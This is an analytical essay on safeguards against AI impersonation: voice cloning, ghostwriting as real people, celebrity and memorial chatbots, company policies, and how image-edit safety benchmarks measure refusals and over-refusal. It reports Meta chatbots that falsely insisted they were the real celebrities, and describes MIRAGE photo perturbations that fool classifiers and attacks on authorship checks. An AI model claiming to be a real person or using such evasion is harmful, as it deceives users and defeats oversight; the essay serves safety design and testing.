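| A family wants to recreate a dead parent's voice | Fails, because the parent can't record a statement | The words are usually harmless | Allow if the parent left permission |
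| A comedian wants to use an impression of a politician | Passes, because the comedian made the recording | A protected-voice check may block it | Allow if listeners will recognise the joke |
| A caller wants a relative's voice to ask for money | Fails unless the caller fakes the statement | A scam filter may catch the script | Refuse |

The patient has the strongest claim of the four but could still fail a strict check. Suppose a woman with motor neurone disease already slurs her words. She may be unable to read OpenAI's statement exactly, and her current speech may not match a clear recording from five years ago. She would then be unable to use her own voice because of a rule meant to protect her from impersonators. A service could offer her a video call with staff, or accept a typed statement that her speech therapist witnesses.

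Her clone also needs looser output rules than an advertising tool. She talks to her family through the clone, so she should be able to swear, flirt, or ask her daughter to send money for a taxi. Once the service has verified that the voice is hers, wrongly blocking a sentence is much worse than an inconvenience, because it stops her from speaking.

The dead parent's case is harder because nobody can give the missing consent. Her children may inherit the recordings without knowing what she would have wanted, and they may disagree. A service could accept a statement she recorded or a clear instruction in her will. Without either, it can still clean up her old recordings, which adds no new words. Having the clone read her own letters aloud seems much less objectionable than having it bless a wedding she never knew about, and a new message about who should inherit the house would clearly invite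 fraud. A company that wanted to help families with no written permission could start by letting the clone read only her letters.

The comedian's impression is a welcome kind of sound-alike. If she performs it herself and uses software only to clean up the audio, the service has little reason to stop her. Cloning the impression is riskier, because the software could then produce any statement in a fairly convincing version of the politician's voice. The service could allow scripts that are obviously comic and ask her to name herself in the audio, since people often share a clip without its caption. Cloning the politician's own voice would require even more caution, because the result may lack the exaggeration that helps listeners recognize an impression.

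Scam calls can fool even people who know what to look for. One person from Massachusetts, with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work, told Consumer Reports about falling for a caller who sounded like a nephew. Another, from New York, went to the bank for $5,000 and refused to believe the teller who said it was a scam. The callers may not have used AI, since such scams are older than the technology. NBC Miami notes that there is little research on how often they involve cloned voices.

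For such a call, the service should rely on consent when the user creates the voice and use the scam filter as a backup. Consumer Reports also recommended collecting payment card details and watermarking the audio. Both could help investigators trace a caller afterwards, but neither would help a grandmother during the call.

The consent check comes first because the patient and the scammer may type the same sentence: "I've had an accident, please send $500." The service can allow the patient's request and refuse the scammer's only because the patient agreed to the use of her voice and the grandson didn't agree to the use of his.

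## Writing text as a real person

A voice-cloning service receives a recording it can examine, but a request for text may contain only a name. If a user types "Write an apology from Dana Reid, our head of operations," a chatbot can produce a plausible letter without having seen anything she has written. An input rule can be applied only to her name and job, and other people may share both.

Some users also paste in writing samples, such as ten of Reid's old emails. But plain text carries no reliable mark of who wrote it. Anyone can delete or retype a signature, and pasted text has no equivalent of a camera's content credentials or a live recording.

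Writing style is weak evidence too. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compared pairs of product reviews, each about 700 words long, using a program that turns a text's style into an embedding. The program distinguished pairs by one writer from pairs by two writers fairly well. But if its scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 7% of pairs by different writers would still count as a match. That is far too many for searching a long list of protected people, and most emails are much shorter than 700 words.

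People often write as other real people. Assistants draft letters for managers, speechwriters write for ministers, novelists invent dialogue for real kings, and comedians publish fake diaries of prime ministers. A rule against writing as a real person would forbid all of this.

### Style, speaker and belief

A request to write as someone can involve imitating a style, speaking as a named person, or making a reader believe that the person wrote the text. Each can happen without the others. A story can imitate Hemingway's style without being presented as his work. A school play can include lines for Churchill in an argument with his cook, and the audience won't think he wrote them. An email reading "Please pay the attached invoice today. Dana" can fool an accountant without imitating Dana's style.

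| | Input rule | Output rule | Change rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitating a style** | Applies only if the user supplies samples | Has little to go on, since a style carries no name | Finds new words in every imitation |
| **Speaking as a named person** | Applies only if the rule covers names as well as samples | Can find a signature or "I, Dana Reid" | Can find statements missing from the supplied text |
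| **Making a reader believe it** | Has no evidence about readers | Can find a missing label, but not who will read the text | Can find an altered quotation or a deleted label |

Most of the harm comes from readers' false beliefs, and none of the rules is based on good evidence about those beliefs. Restricting style imitation instead would block the Hemingway story but not the invoice, though designers may be tempted to do it because pasted samples are easy to detect.

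Impersonation in writing doesn't need AI either. Gupta and Ishihara mention the murders of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, whose killers sent text messages in the victims' style to mislead investigators. A language model mainly makes such forgery easier to do on a large scale.

### How well models imitate individual writers

A ban on imitating style would be more useful if models were very good at it. Most models have done badly when tested on imitating the style of ordinary people.

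Gupta and Ishihara chose, from 2,144 Amazon reviewers, the 100 whose style varied least between reviews. For each reviewer, they gave six models three reviews and asked for a new one about a different kind of product, then repeated this with three other reviews. They used both a simple instruction and a detailed one that forbade copying, so each model wrote 400 reviews. An imitation succeeded if its style was close enough to the real reviews to count as the same writer's.

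Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. On average, every model except Gemini produced text at least as far from the target's style as a random stranger's review.

Gemini's success came largely from copying. With the simple instruction, it reproduced 743 sentences exactly across 200 reviews, and it still reproduced 690 when the instruction forbade copying. By comparison, the 100 people together repeated only 58 sentences exactly between their first three reviews and their other three. Sometimes Gemini changed only the subject, as when it replaced "fitbit" with "the developers" in a reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part".

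Consistent writers were easier to imitate, but writers with unusual styles were not. The researchers deliberately chose consistent writers, so the success rates would probably be even lower for a typical reviewer. However, they tested models from around January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Other studies mostly agree. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o, a much older model, rewrite one person's text in another's style. The rewritten texts failed to get past established programs for checking authorship. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models samples of a person's writing and a summary of what the new text should cover. According to Gupta and Ishihara, the models struggled with blogs and forum posts but did better with news articles and emails, which makes forged emails from managers more of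 a concern. Gupta and Ishihara also cite work by Alperin and colleagues, whose more deliberate attacks on authorship checks succeeded up to 78% of the time.

But as Gupta and Ishihara point out, text that fails an authorship program's test may still convince a reader who isn't looking closely at the style. An employee who gets a short email from "Dana" will probably look at the name and the request, not the style. So these results are weak evidence that people are safe from impersonation, and they suggest that banning style imitation would prevent little of it.

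### Text that the user supplies

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule for text that users paste in or upload. A model should translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, reformat or correct such text even if it would not write the same material unprompted. For example, it could translate an explicit scene in a novel for a publisher. The model must not add forbidden material, fill in missing parts or improve dangerous details. This permission never covers sexual content involving minors.

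This is a change rule for text. OpenAI argues that transforming material the user already has adds little risk, especially since simpler tools can also translate and reformat it.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with each person's name, class year and phone number. The model should produce it, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation of the spec. Yet under a separate privacy rule, the model shouldn't provide private information about people, even if it is available online. It may give a user the mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal one. So a model can copy a private phone number from the user's file but shouldn't look up the same number itself. Under these rules, supplying someone's data makes the model more willing to help, whereas an input rule would make it less willing.

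OpenAI also tells the model to assume that the user has the right to supply the text, partly because the model often lacks the context to judge. The company relies on other measures against misuse, such as blocking requests, monitoring unusual activity and responding to reports.

These rules come from the October 2025 version of the spec. OpenAI updated it in August 2026, and the *Model Release Notes* list changes on other subjects, plus some unspecified "small changes".

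It would be very disruptive for AI systems to stop assuming that users have the right to their text, though the assumption may sound naive. Ordinary documents are full of personal data. People ask chatbots to summarise a customer's complaint, translate a doctor's letter, correct a job reference and sort a list of wedding guests. Refusing all these requests would be the same mistake as refusing to brighten any photo of a real person.

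Asking for consent wouldn't help much. A tenant who wants to understand a threatening letter from a landlord shouldn't need the landlord's permission to have it summarised.

### When the supplied data should still matter

OpenAI's argument about low added risk is weaker when transforming data makes it much easier to misuse. A spreadsheet of 5,000 phone numbers is more useful to a spammer than a scanned directory containing the same numbers.

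The argument is weakest for profiles of private people. Suppose a man pastes in a former partner's public running log, a newsletter from her child's school and a year of her photo captions, and asks for a timetable of where she is each day and when she is alone. Every fact comes from what he supplied, so a change rule based only on new facts would allow it. But the timetable shows him something that no single source did. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain the problem, since the timetable takes information out of the settings where she shared it.

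A better rule for such requests would be to compare what a reader learns from the result with what they could learn from each source alone. The system should be especially careful if the result reveals where a private person lives, when she is at home or her state of health. This rule needn't stop a biographer from arranging a dead politician's letters by date, or a job applicant from combining three old CVs.

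Companies' usage policies cover profiling. OpenAI forbids attempts to compromise people's privacy, including to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" their private or sensitive information without authorisation. One clause of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans profiles for sale, licensing or disclosure to third parties without the person's awareness and agreement, but only if they serve some other prohibited use. Another bans compiling dossiers in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone. The former partner's timetable falls under the ban on dossiers even if the man never shows it to anyone.

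Both companies' wordings depend on facts outside the text. A user can call a dossier on a private woman's daily movements "research", and a model that accepts that description will help, even though few legitimate projects need such information. The type of result should therefore count for more than the stated purpose.

### Anthropic's rules on impersonation

Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals with Claude's honesty, while its usage policy deals with the honesty of Claude's users. In Anthropic's summary, the constitution asks Claude to hold high standards of honesty and to weigh the values at stake carefully when avoiding harm. The honesty standards apply to Claude's sincere assertions, but not to what Anthropic calls "performative assertions". Zvi Mowshowitz's examples of these, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, are playing devil's advocate and playing another character.

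Drafting an email as Dana Reid is performative in this sense, even if the user plans to deceive the accountant with it, because the user knows that Claude isn't Reid. Claude's own honesty therefore gives it no reason to refuse the forgery. Any reason to refuse has to come from the harm to Reid and the accountant, which Claude can weigh only if something in the conversation reveals it.

The constitution is stricter about what Claude says about itself. Claude may play a human character in a game the user has set up, but it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

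The usage policy bans customers from using Claude to impersonate real people or organisations "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", or to convince people that they are talking to a human. It makes an exception for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". It also bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official or news outlet, including fabricated statements and endorsements.

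The current clause improves on an earlier wording. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) records the policy as it stood in April, when it banned impersonating a human by "presenting results as human-generated". Taken literally, that could cover a manager who sends a thank-you note that Claude drafted for her. Her note is easier to defend under the current clause, which concerns false attribution, because she made the message her own by reading it, agreeing with it and sending it.

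However, the policy still relies on purposes that a model often can't detect. OpenAI similarly concedes in its Model Spec that scams and spam are hard to address through the model's behaviour because the harm depends on how people use the text afterwards.

### Chatbots that pose as real people

A chatbot can speak as a real person for months, and its builder may supply only a name, a photo and a short description. On 29 August 2025, Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reported dozens of such bots on Meta's services. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two Swift bots labelled "parody".

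The label had little effect. According to Engadget's *Meta reportedly allowed unauthorized celebrity AI chatbots on its services*, the bots kept insisting they were the real people. One modelled on an underage celebrity also produced a lifelike shirtless image of him. The Annapurna Express' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* adds that the employee's three bots had more than 10 million interactions before Meta removed them. Meta deleted about a dozen bots shortly before the report appeared. It acknowledged they had broken its policies and blamed enforcement failures.

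An output rule could have caught the bots' most obvious fault, since "I am the real Taylor Swift" is easy to detect in a reply. But a company can also act when somebody creates a bot, because it receives the name, photo and description together. As with cloned voices, this is the best time to ask for consent. The company can later check the bot's messages for sexual content, claims to be the real person, and statements that contradict a parody label.

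Users have also made bots of ordinary people. Character.AI is a site where users create characters and talk to them. In October 2024, Drew Crecente found a bot there with the name and yearbook photo of his daughter Jennifer, whose former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. Character.AI removed the bot after the family complained publicly. The same month, it deleted bots of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers whose deaths had made national news.

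In each of these cases the company acted only after someone found the bot, and a family can't search every site for a dead child's name. A company could hold back any new public bot that combines a full name with a realistic photo until its maker shows they have permission. This would delay some harmless bots of invented people, but their makers could use a drawing instead.

The case for refusing is weaker when someone builds a private chatbot from a dead person's messages. After Roman Mazurenko died in 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda collected thousands of his text messages from people who knew him, trained a chatbot on the messages, and released it in 2016. Some friends found it comforting, but others wanted nothing to do with it.

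In 2020, Joshua Barbeau used a website called Project December to talk to a simulation of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier. He gave it a short description of her and a few of her old messages. The site ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. In 2021 OpenAI asked the site's creator, Jason Rohrer, to add filters and monitoring, and ended his access when he refused.

A strict input rule would have stopped both projects, because neither Mazurenko nor Pereira could consent. That seems too harsh for Barbeau, who used his fiancée's messages to him for conversations nobody else needed to see. Releasing a bot to the public is different, because strangers can then make the dead person appear to say anything. A sensible default would be to allow private bots with regular reminders that the replies come from an AI, and to require permission from the person or their family before making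 a bot public.

A company can also offer a system that retrieves a person's messages without simulating the person. If a widow asks what her husband wrote about their trip to Lisbon, the system can find and quote his messages. This transforms text she supplied and attributes no new words to him.

However, someone could upload messages from a former partner who is alive and would hate to be imitated by a chatbot, and the upload would look the same as Barbeau's. The company could ask whether the person has died and request evidence, but a determined user could lie. The company could at least refuse to produce sexual conversations in the voice of any real person, living or dead, since consent is hard to establish.

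### One email in four versions

Suppose an employee pastes in ten emails from Dana Reid and asks for a new one in her style. The table shows how three simple rules would treat four versions of the request. The input rule forbids using someone's writing without consent, the output rule forbids text that is harmful on its face, and the change rule forbids attributing new statements to a real person.

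| Version | Input rule | Output rule | Change rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid asked for the draft | Allows it if the system can confirm her consent | Allows | Refuses |
| The employee will send it without her knowledge | Refuses, unless the employee lies | Allows, if the message looks ordinary | Refuses |
| The email is a labelled parody | Refuses | Allows | Refuses |
| A news story needs a quotation from her | Allows, if the user supplies only her name | Allows, unless the request reveals the plan | Refuses |

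**Reid asked for the draft.** She wants to tell her team that the office will close at noon on Friday, and she will read the email before it goes out. This is ordinary ghostwriting, and the system should help. The change rule would wrongly block it, because every ghostwritten email contains new statements. The input rule would allow it only with evidence of Reid's consent, which the ten pasted emails don't provide. An email program has better evidence than a chatbot, because Reid can give her assistant access to her account and approve each draft there.

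**The employee will send it without Reid's knowledge.** As with the two thank-you notes discussed earlier, the text alone can't show whether Reid, the manager, agreed. If the employee admits that she doesn't know, the system should refuse. Otherwise it has to judge how much damage a forgery could do. A message announcing an early closing on Friday is fairly low-risk, so the system can write it. The system should be more cautious with a request for a payment, a password or a confession, and could write an unsigned draft for Reid to approve.

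Before sending a message as Reid, an AI agent that can send emails itself should also check that she has authorised it to use the account. This check depends on access to the account, so it works even if the agent can't judge the style or the employee's honesty.

**The email is a labelled parody.** The employee wants an email for a leaving party in which Reid announces that all meetings will now take place on one leg. She hasn't agreed, but requiring her consent would spoil the joke and give managers a veto over being teased. The label helps, but as with the minister's wooden nose, the claim is too absurd to mislead readers even without one. The system should refuse if the joke is about Reid's disability or sex life, because it would humiliate her even with a label.

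A user working on a news article asks the system to write a two-sentence quotation from Reid about redundancies. The system can do this without her emails, so a rule about writing samples doesn't apply. Even if the quotation is polite, plausible and flattering, printing it is wrong because readers will believe she said it. The system should refuse to invent the quotation and offer a list of questions to send her instead.

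If Reid's press officer asks for a draft quotation for Reid to approve, the system can write one, as press officers often do. If a journalist pastes in an interview with her, the system can choose a quotation from it. A strict change rule works very well here because a simple program can check that every word inside the quotation marks appears in the transcript in the same order, with any cuts marked. The program can't detect whether a cut has changed her meaning, so an editor should still read the sentences around it.

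## Testing a safeguard and reading its errors

Suppose an image editor refuses to show the colleague from the office party as a defendant in court. The refusal alone doesn't reveal which rule it applied. The editor may have reacted to a photo of a real person, to the word "defendant", or to the accusation the edit would add. To find out, a tester has to change one of these while keeping the others the same.

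### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can find out whether the photo or the instruction caused a refusal by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If an editor brightens a landscape but refuses to brighten a portrait, the portrait caused the refusal. If it brightens the portrait but won't put the person in a courtroom, the refusal came from the instruction.

EditSafetyBench, the benchmark Yang and colleagues used for the results described earlier, does both. Each image gets the same three neutral, three softening and three harmful instructions. None of them mentions anything specific to one image, so any difference in results between safe and unsafe images must come from the images.

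The team ran all 5,940 combinations on Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor, one online and one downloaded. The downloaded version refused nothing. The table shows the percentage of requests the other three blocked, alongside what each kind of rule would block if a system applied it perfectly. The input rule here targets harmful material, because the benchmark doesn't cover whose data the user supplies.

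| Image and instruction | Input rule | Output rule | Change rule | Gemini | GPT | Qwen online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Safe, softening | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Safe, harmful | 0 | 100 | 100 | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 |
| Unsafe, neutral | 100 | 100 | 0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe, softening | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 |
| Unsafe, harmful | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 |

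Gemini and GPT come closest to the change rule. Replacing a neutral instruction with a harmful one raised Gemini's refusal rate on safe images by 76 percentage points. Replacing a safe image with an unsafe one while keeping the instruction neutral raised it by only 14 points.

However, a filter that checked only the instruction's words would produce the same pattern as a change rule. GPT refused one harmful instruction every time and allowed another 33% of the time, even though a moderation tool gave both texts the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT reacted to particular words, such as "inappropriate". Distinguishing a change rule from a word filter requires testing instructions whose effect depends on the picture, such as the earlier request to dress a woman in the outfit from a second picture.

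On Alibaba's online service, by contrast, an unsafe image raised the blocking rate from about 2% to 12%, while the instruction made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues attribute this to basic text filtering, but the figures look more like a weak input rule. Nearly half of the service's blocks on unsafe images involved sexual images, so it may be running a nudity detector on uploads.

The clearest mistakes are the refusals to soften an unsafe image, since neither an output rule nor a change rule would cause them.

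The results also differ widely between kinds of content. A third of the instructions were harmful, so a system that refused exactly those would allow 67% of requests whatever the picture showed. In the hate category, GPT allowed 66% of requests on safe images and 68% on unsafe ones, so the picture apparently made no difference. In the sexual category, it allowed 60% on safe images and 15% on unsafe ones. A company that reported only its average could hide that its image check works for little besides nudity.

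### What EditSafetyBench leaves out

The benchmark records only whether an editor returned a picture, so an editor that responded to a harmful instruction with a harmless picture would count as having allowed the request. The benchmark also uses just nine instructions, which is a small number given how much the wording affected GPT.

Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to choose the safe images with the lowest scores and the unsafe images with the highest, so borderline images are missing. OpenAI's editor may also have had an advantage, because another OpenAI tool had already detected the unsafe images easily.

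Google's and OpenAI's editors behaved similarly in EditSafetyBench, but their successors may not. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which used only written requests, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 refused one request in all three attempts, though it only described a bartender who had just taken a customer's order.

EditSafetyBench doesn't test consent. For both Gemini and GPT, allow rates for human-made and AI-made images differed by less than two percentage points, which suggests that neither checked whether an upload was a real photo. But the benchmark also covers subjects such as spam and hateful symbols, so it is weak evidence about how the editors treat photos of people.

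To test a consent check, a designer could recruit 200 volunteers and submit each one's photo three times with the same instruction, once with the volunteer's recorded agreement, once with a stranger's, and once with no recording. A working check should accept only the first submission. If it also accepts the second, it only checks that a recording exists.

A comparison between requests with and without a photo also needs a blank image as a control. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 1,319 harmless requests on models that accept pictures. Gemma-3-12B refused 4.5% of the requests as plain text, 15.6% with a blank image attached, and 15.5% with a photo. Without the blank image, a tester would have attributed the increase to the photo, when attaching any image seems to have the same effect.

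The safe and unsafe pictures should also be as similar as possible. In EditSafetyBench they are separate pictures, which may differ in style as well as safety. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* gets closer pairs by editing harmful pictures into safe ones. But every edited picture is then safe, so a classifier might score well just by detecting traces of editing. Making a small, unrelated edit to the harmful pictures would remove that clue.

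### How to score a neutral edit to an unsafe image

EditSafetyBench counts a refusal to brighten a violent photo as a success, a choice Yang and colleagues call debatable. They think the right answer depends on the product and its policy.

On this measure, a perfect change rule gets 0% and a strict input rule gets 100%, so a company that deliberately chose a change rule would look negligent. It seems better to report these cases separately and compare them with the company's written policy. That policy could also distinguish between images. A journalist sharpening a photo of a police beating may be preserving evidence, but hardly anyone has a good reason to sharpen a leaked nude.

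### What the grader judges

In UniSAFE, published in March 2026, Lee and colleagues graded the images that systems produced. For image editing, three AI models judged the results. Each model received the original image, the instruction and the edited image, and had to base its verdict "primarily and decisively on the Generated Image". The original was included only to show what the edit had added or changed.

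The judges therefore apply an output rule. UniSAFE's uploads are meant to be harmless, so any harm in the result is usually new, and a change rule would mostly give the same verdicts. The verdicts would differ for a harmful upload, because the judges would flag a violent photo even if the editor had only brightened it. A designer who wants to test a change rule should ask the judges which harmful content is in the result but not in the original.

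The judges can also lack facts they need. One of UniSAFE's categories covers using a person's likeness without consent to sell goods, but a picture and an instruction don't show whether the person agreed.

The judges' combined scores correlated very closely with those of three human annotators (0.962, where 1 is perfect). But this figure compares 20 averages, one for each combination of system and task, so it doesn't show that people and judges agreed about individual pictures. When Gemini 2.5 merged several pictures into one, one judge rated 37% of the results harmful and another 54%. A designer can use such judges to compare two systems, but the percentages are only approximate.

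UniSAFE's severity scale also favours refusals. A refusal scores 0, a harmless result 1, a moderately harmful one 2 and a very harmful one 3, so a lower average is better. In one task that presented the instruction as text inside a picture, the open model Show-o gave no harmful answers and averaged 1.00. GPT-5 gave harmful answers 5.5% of the time but averaged 0.42 because it often refused. A system that refused everything would get a perfect 0. A designer therefore needs a separate set of acceptable requests to measure over-refusal.

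### Finding the check that refused

A single refusal rate can combine an input classifier's blocks, the model's own refusals and an output classifier's blocks. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports them separately. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of text prompts for measuring over-refusal, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to refuse less could therefore remove at most about a quarter of the combined total.

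Error messages can help a tester find the stage at which a safeguard blocked a request. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error from the company's image service that lists the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". The user also says the service can return fewer pictures than requested without explaining why. A tester who counted only error messages would miss those blocks, so the test should also record how many pictures came back.

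### Photos altered to trigger a refusal

An input check can also refuse a harmless photo because somebody altered it to trigger a refusal. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this weakness to protect people who post pictures online.

Their software changes each colour value in a photo by at most 16 steps on a 255-step scale, which is usually hard to see. It chooses changes that move the photo's embeddings in several openly available models closer to those of sexually explicit pictures and text. Companies' classifiers seem to rely on similar features, so they flag the altered photo as forbidden and block the edit, whatever the user asked for.

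The researchers tested 148 images on GPT-Image-2, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image and Grok-Imagine-Image. These image editors refused more than 88% of the time, even though some requests were harmless, such as putting a person in an office. The altered photos mostly still triggered refusals after ordinary compression and resizing.

The owner in effect attaches an input rule to the photo. This protects a private person without requiring them to put their face in a company's database. But it can't protect copies that other people have already saved, and an editor running on someone's own computer may have no check for the photo to trigger. A determined person with technical skills can also remove much of the protection. The method may stop working when a company updates its classifier, and its success against Grok varied considerably during June 2026.

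A politician's office could use the same method to alter its press photos so that nobody could use them for satire. Someone who uploaded one just to crop it might then look like a person uploading pornography. A company should therefore have staff look at the photo before it suspends an account over flagged uploads.

Nasery and colleagues argue that companies tolerate false positives because a harmful picture hurts them more than a refused edit. That is probably true for the company, but users bear most of the harm from refusals. A designer can add altered copies of harmless photos to the test and count how many more the system blocks.

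### One million edits

Suppose a service receives one million requests to edit photos of real people, and 3% are abusive, about the share that *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found in Grok's public image conversations. That makes 30,000 abusive requests and 970,000 acceptable ones.

An input rule against editing any photo of a real person blocks 970,000 acceptable edits. It also stops all the abuse, but only if the service recognises every real person. If the service missed them 1% of the time, 300 abusive edits would get through.

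Suppose the service instead uses an output check with the 87% recall that OpenAI measured for the image layer of Images 2.0 and an assumed false-positive rate of 1%. The check would catch 26,100 abusive edits, miss 3,900, and block 9,700 acceptable ones.

To compare the two, let a wrongly blocked edit cost 1 and a missed abusive edit cost *k*. Refusing everything costs 970,000, and the check costs 9,700 + 3,900*k*. The two are equal when *k* is about 246, so refusing everything is better only if one miss is worse than 246 wrongful blocks. With *p* for the share of abusive requests, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, the break-even point is

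*k* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / (*p*(1 − *r*))

The service could also allow everything. Compared with that, the check prevents 26,100 abusive edits but causes 9,700 wrongful blocks, so it is worth having if a miss is worse than about 0.4 wrongful blocks. The table changes one figure at a time, and its last two columns give the range of *k* in which the check is the best of the three options.

| Case | Acceptable edits blocked | Abusive edits missed | Check beats allowing everything above | Refusing everything beats check above |
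|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 9,700 | 3,900 | 0.4 | 246 |
| 0.1% of requests abusive | 9,990 | 130 | 11 | 7,608 |
| 90% of requests abusive | 1,000 | 117,000 | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| Recall of 50% | 9,700 | 15,000 | 0.6 | 64 |
| False-positive rate of 10% | 97,000 | 3,900 | 3.7 | 224 |

A total ban makes sense for a service where nearly all requests are abusive, as may be true of a site that advertises undressing people, but it is very hard to justify where abuse is rare. The false-positive rate barely affects the choice between the check and a total ban, because the ban blocks every acceptable edit. The rate matters much more when a company is deciding whether to have a check at all.

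A designer also needs to know which conversations a recall figure is based on. The Delft researchers tested their AI classifier on 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged. Its recall was about 98% for each of its two labels, which is consistent with one missed case per label. But if it missed one violation in every 100 unflagged conversations, the rate considered earlier, its recall on the full data would be only about 76%. One case in 100 is too few to estimate that rate precisely, so the true number of missed cases in the full data could be close to zero or above 2,000. A better test would include many more unflagged conversations and weight the results to match real use.

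### How bad a miss is

A miss should usually count for much more than a wrongful block, because a user whose edit is refused can often find another tool, while the person in an abusive picture never chose to take part. But misses also vary far more than wrongful blocks do.

Suppose 99% of the 3,900 misses are each as bad as 20 wrongful blocks, and the other 1% are each as bad as 50,000, like a realistic nude of a schoolgirl that spreads through her school. The average miss is then as bad as about 520 wrongful blocks. That is above the threshold of 246, so refusing everything would be better than using the check, even though 99% of the misses are far below the threshold. UniSAFE's scale can't represent such differences, because a very harmful picture scores only one point more than a moderately harmful one.

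Designers should therefore assign a weight to each kind of miss and add up the weighted misses. They should choose the weights before seeing the results, since weights are easy to adjust afterwards to favour a particular system. The weights will always be partly a matter of judgment, so it is worth checking whether doubling or halving any one of them changes the decision.

A few terrible misses don't justify refusing every edit if the company can tell which kinds of request they come from. Suppose 900,000 of the million requests only brighten, crop or restore a photo. The other 100,000 change someone's body, clothes or pose, and they include all 30,000 abusive requests. Refusing that whole group is better than using the check if a miss is worse than about 18 wrongful blocks. It also blocks only 70,000 acceptable edits, while refusing every request would block 970,000. But if the company mistook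 1% of the abusive requests for harmless ones, it would let 300 of them through, so it should still check the results of edits that seem harmless.
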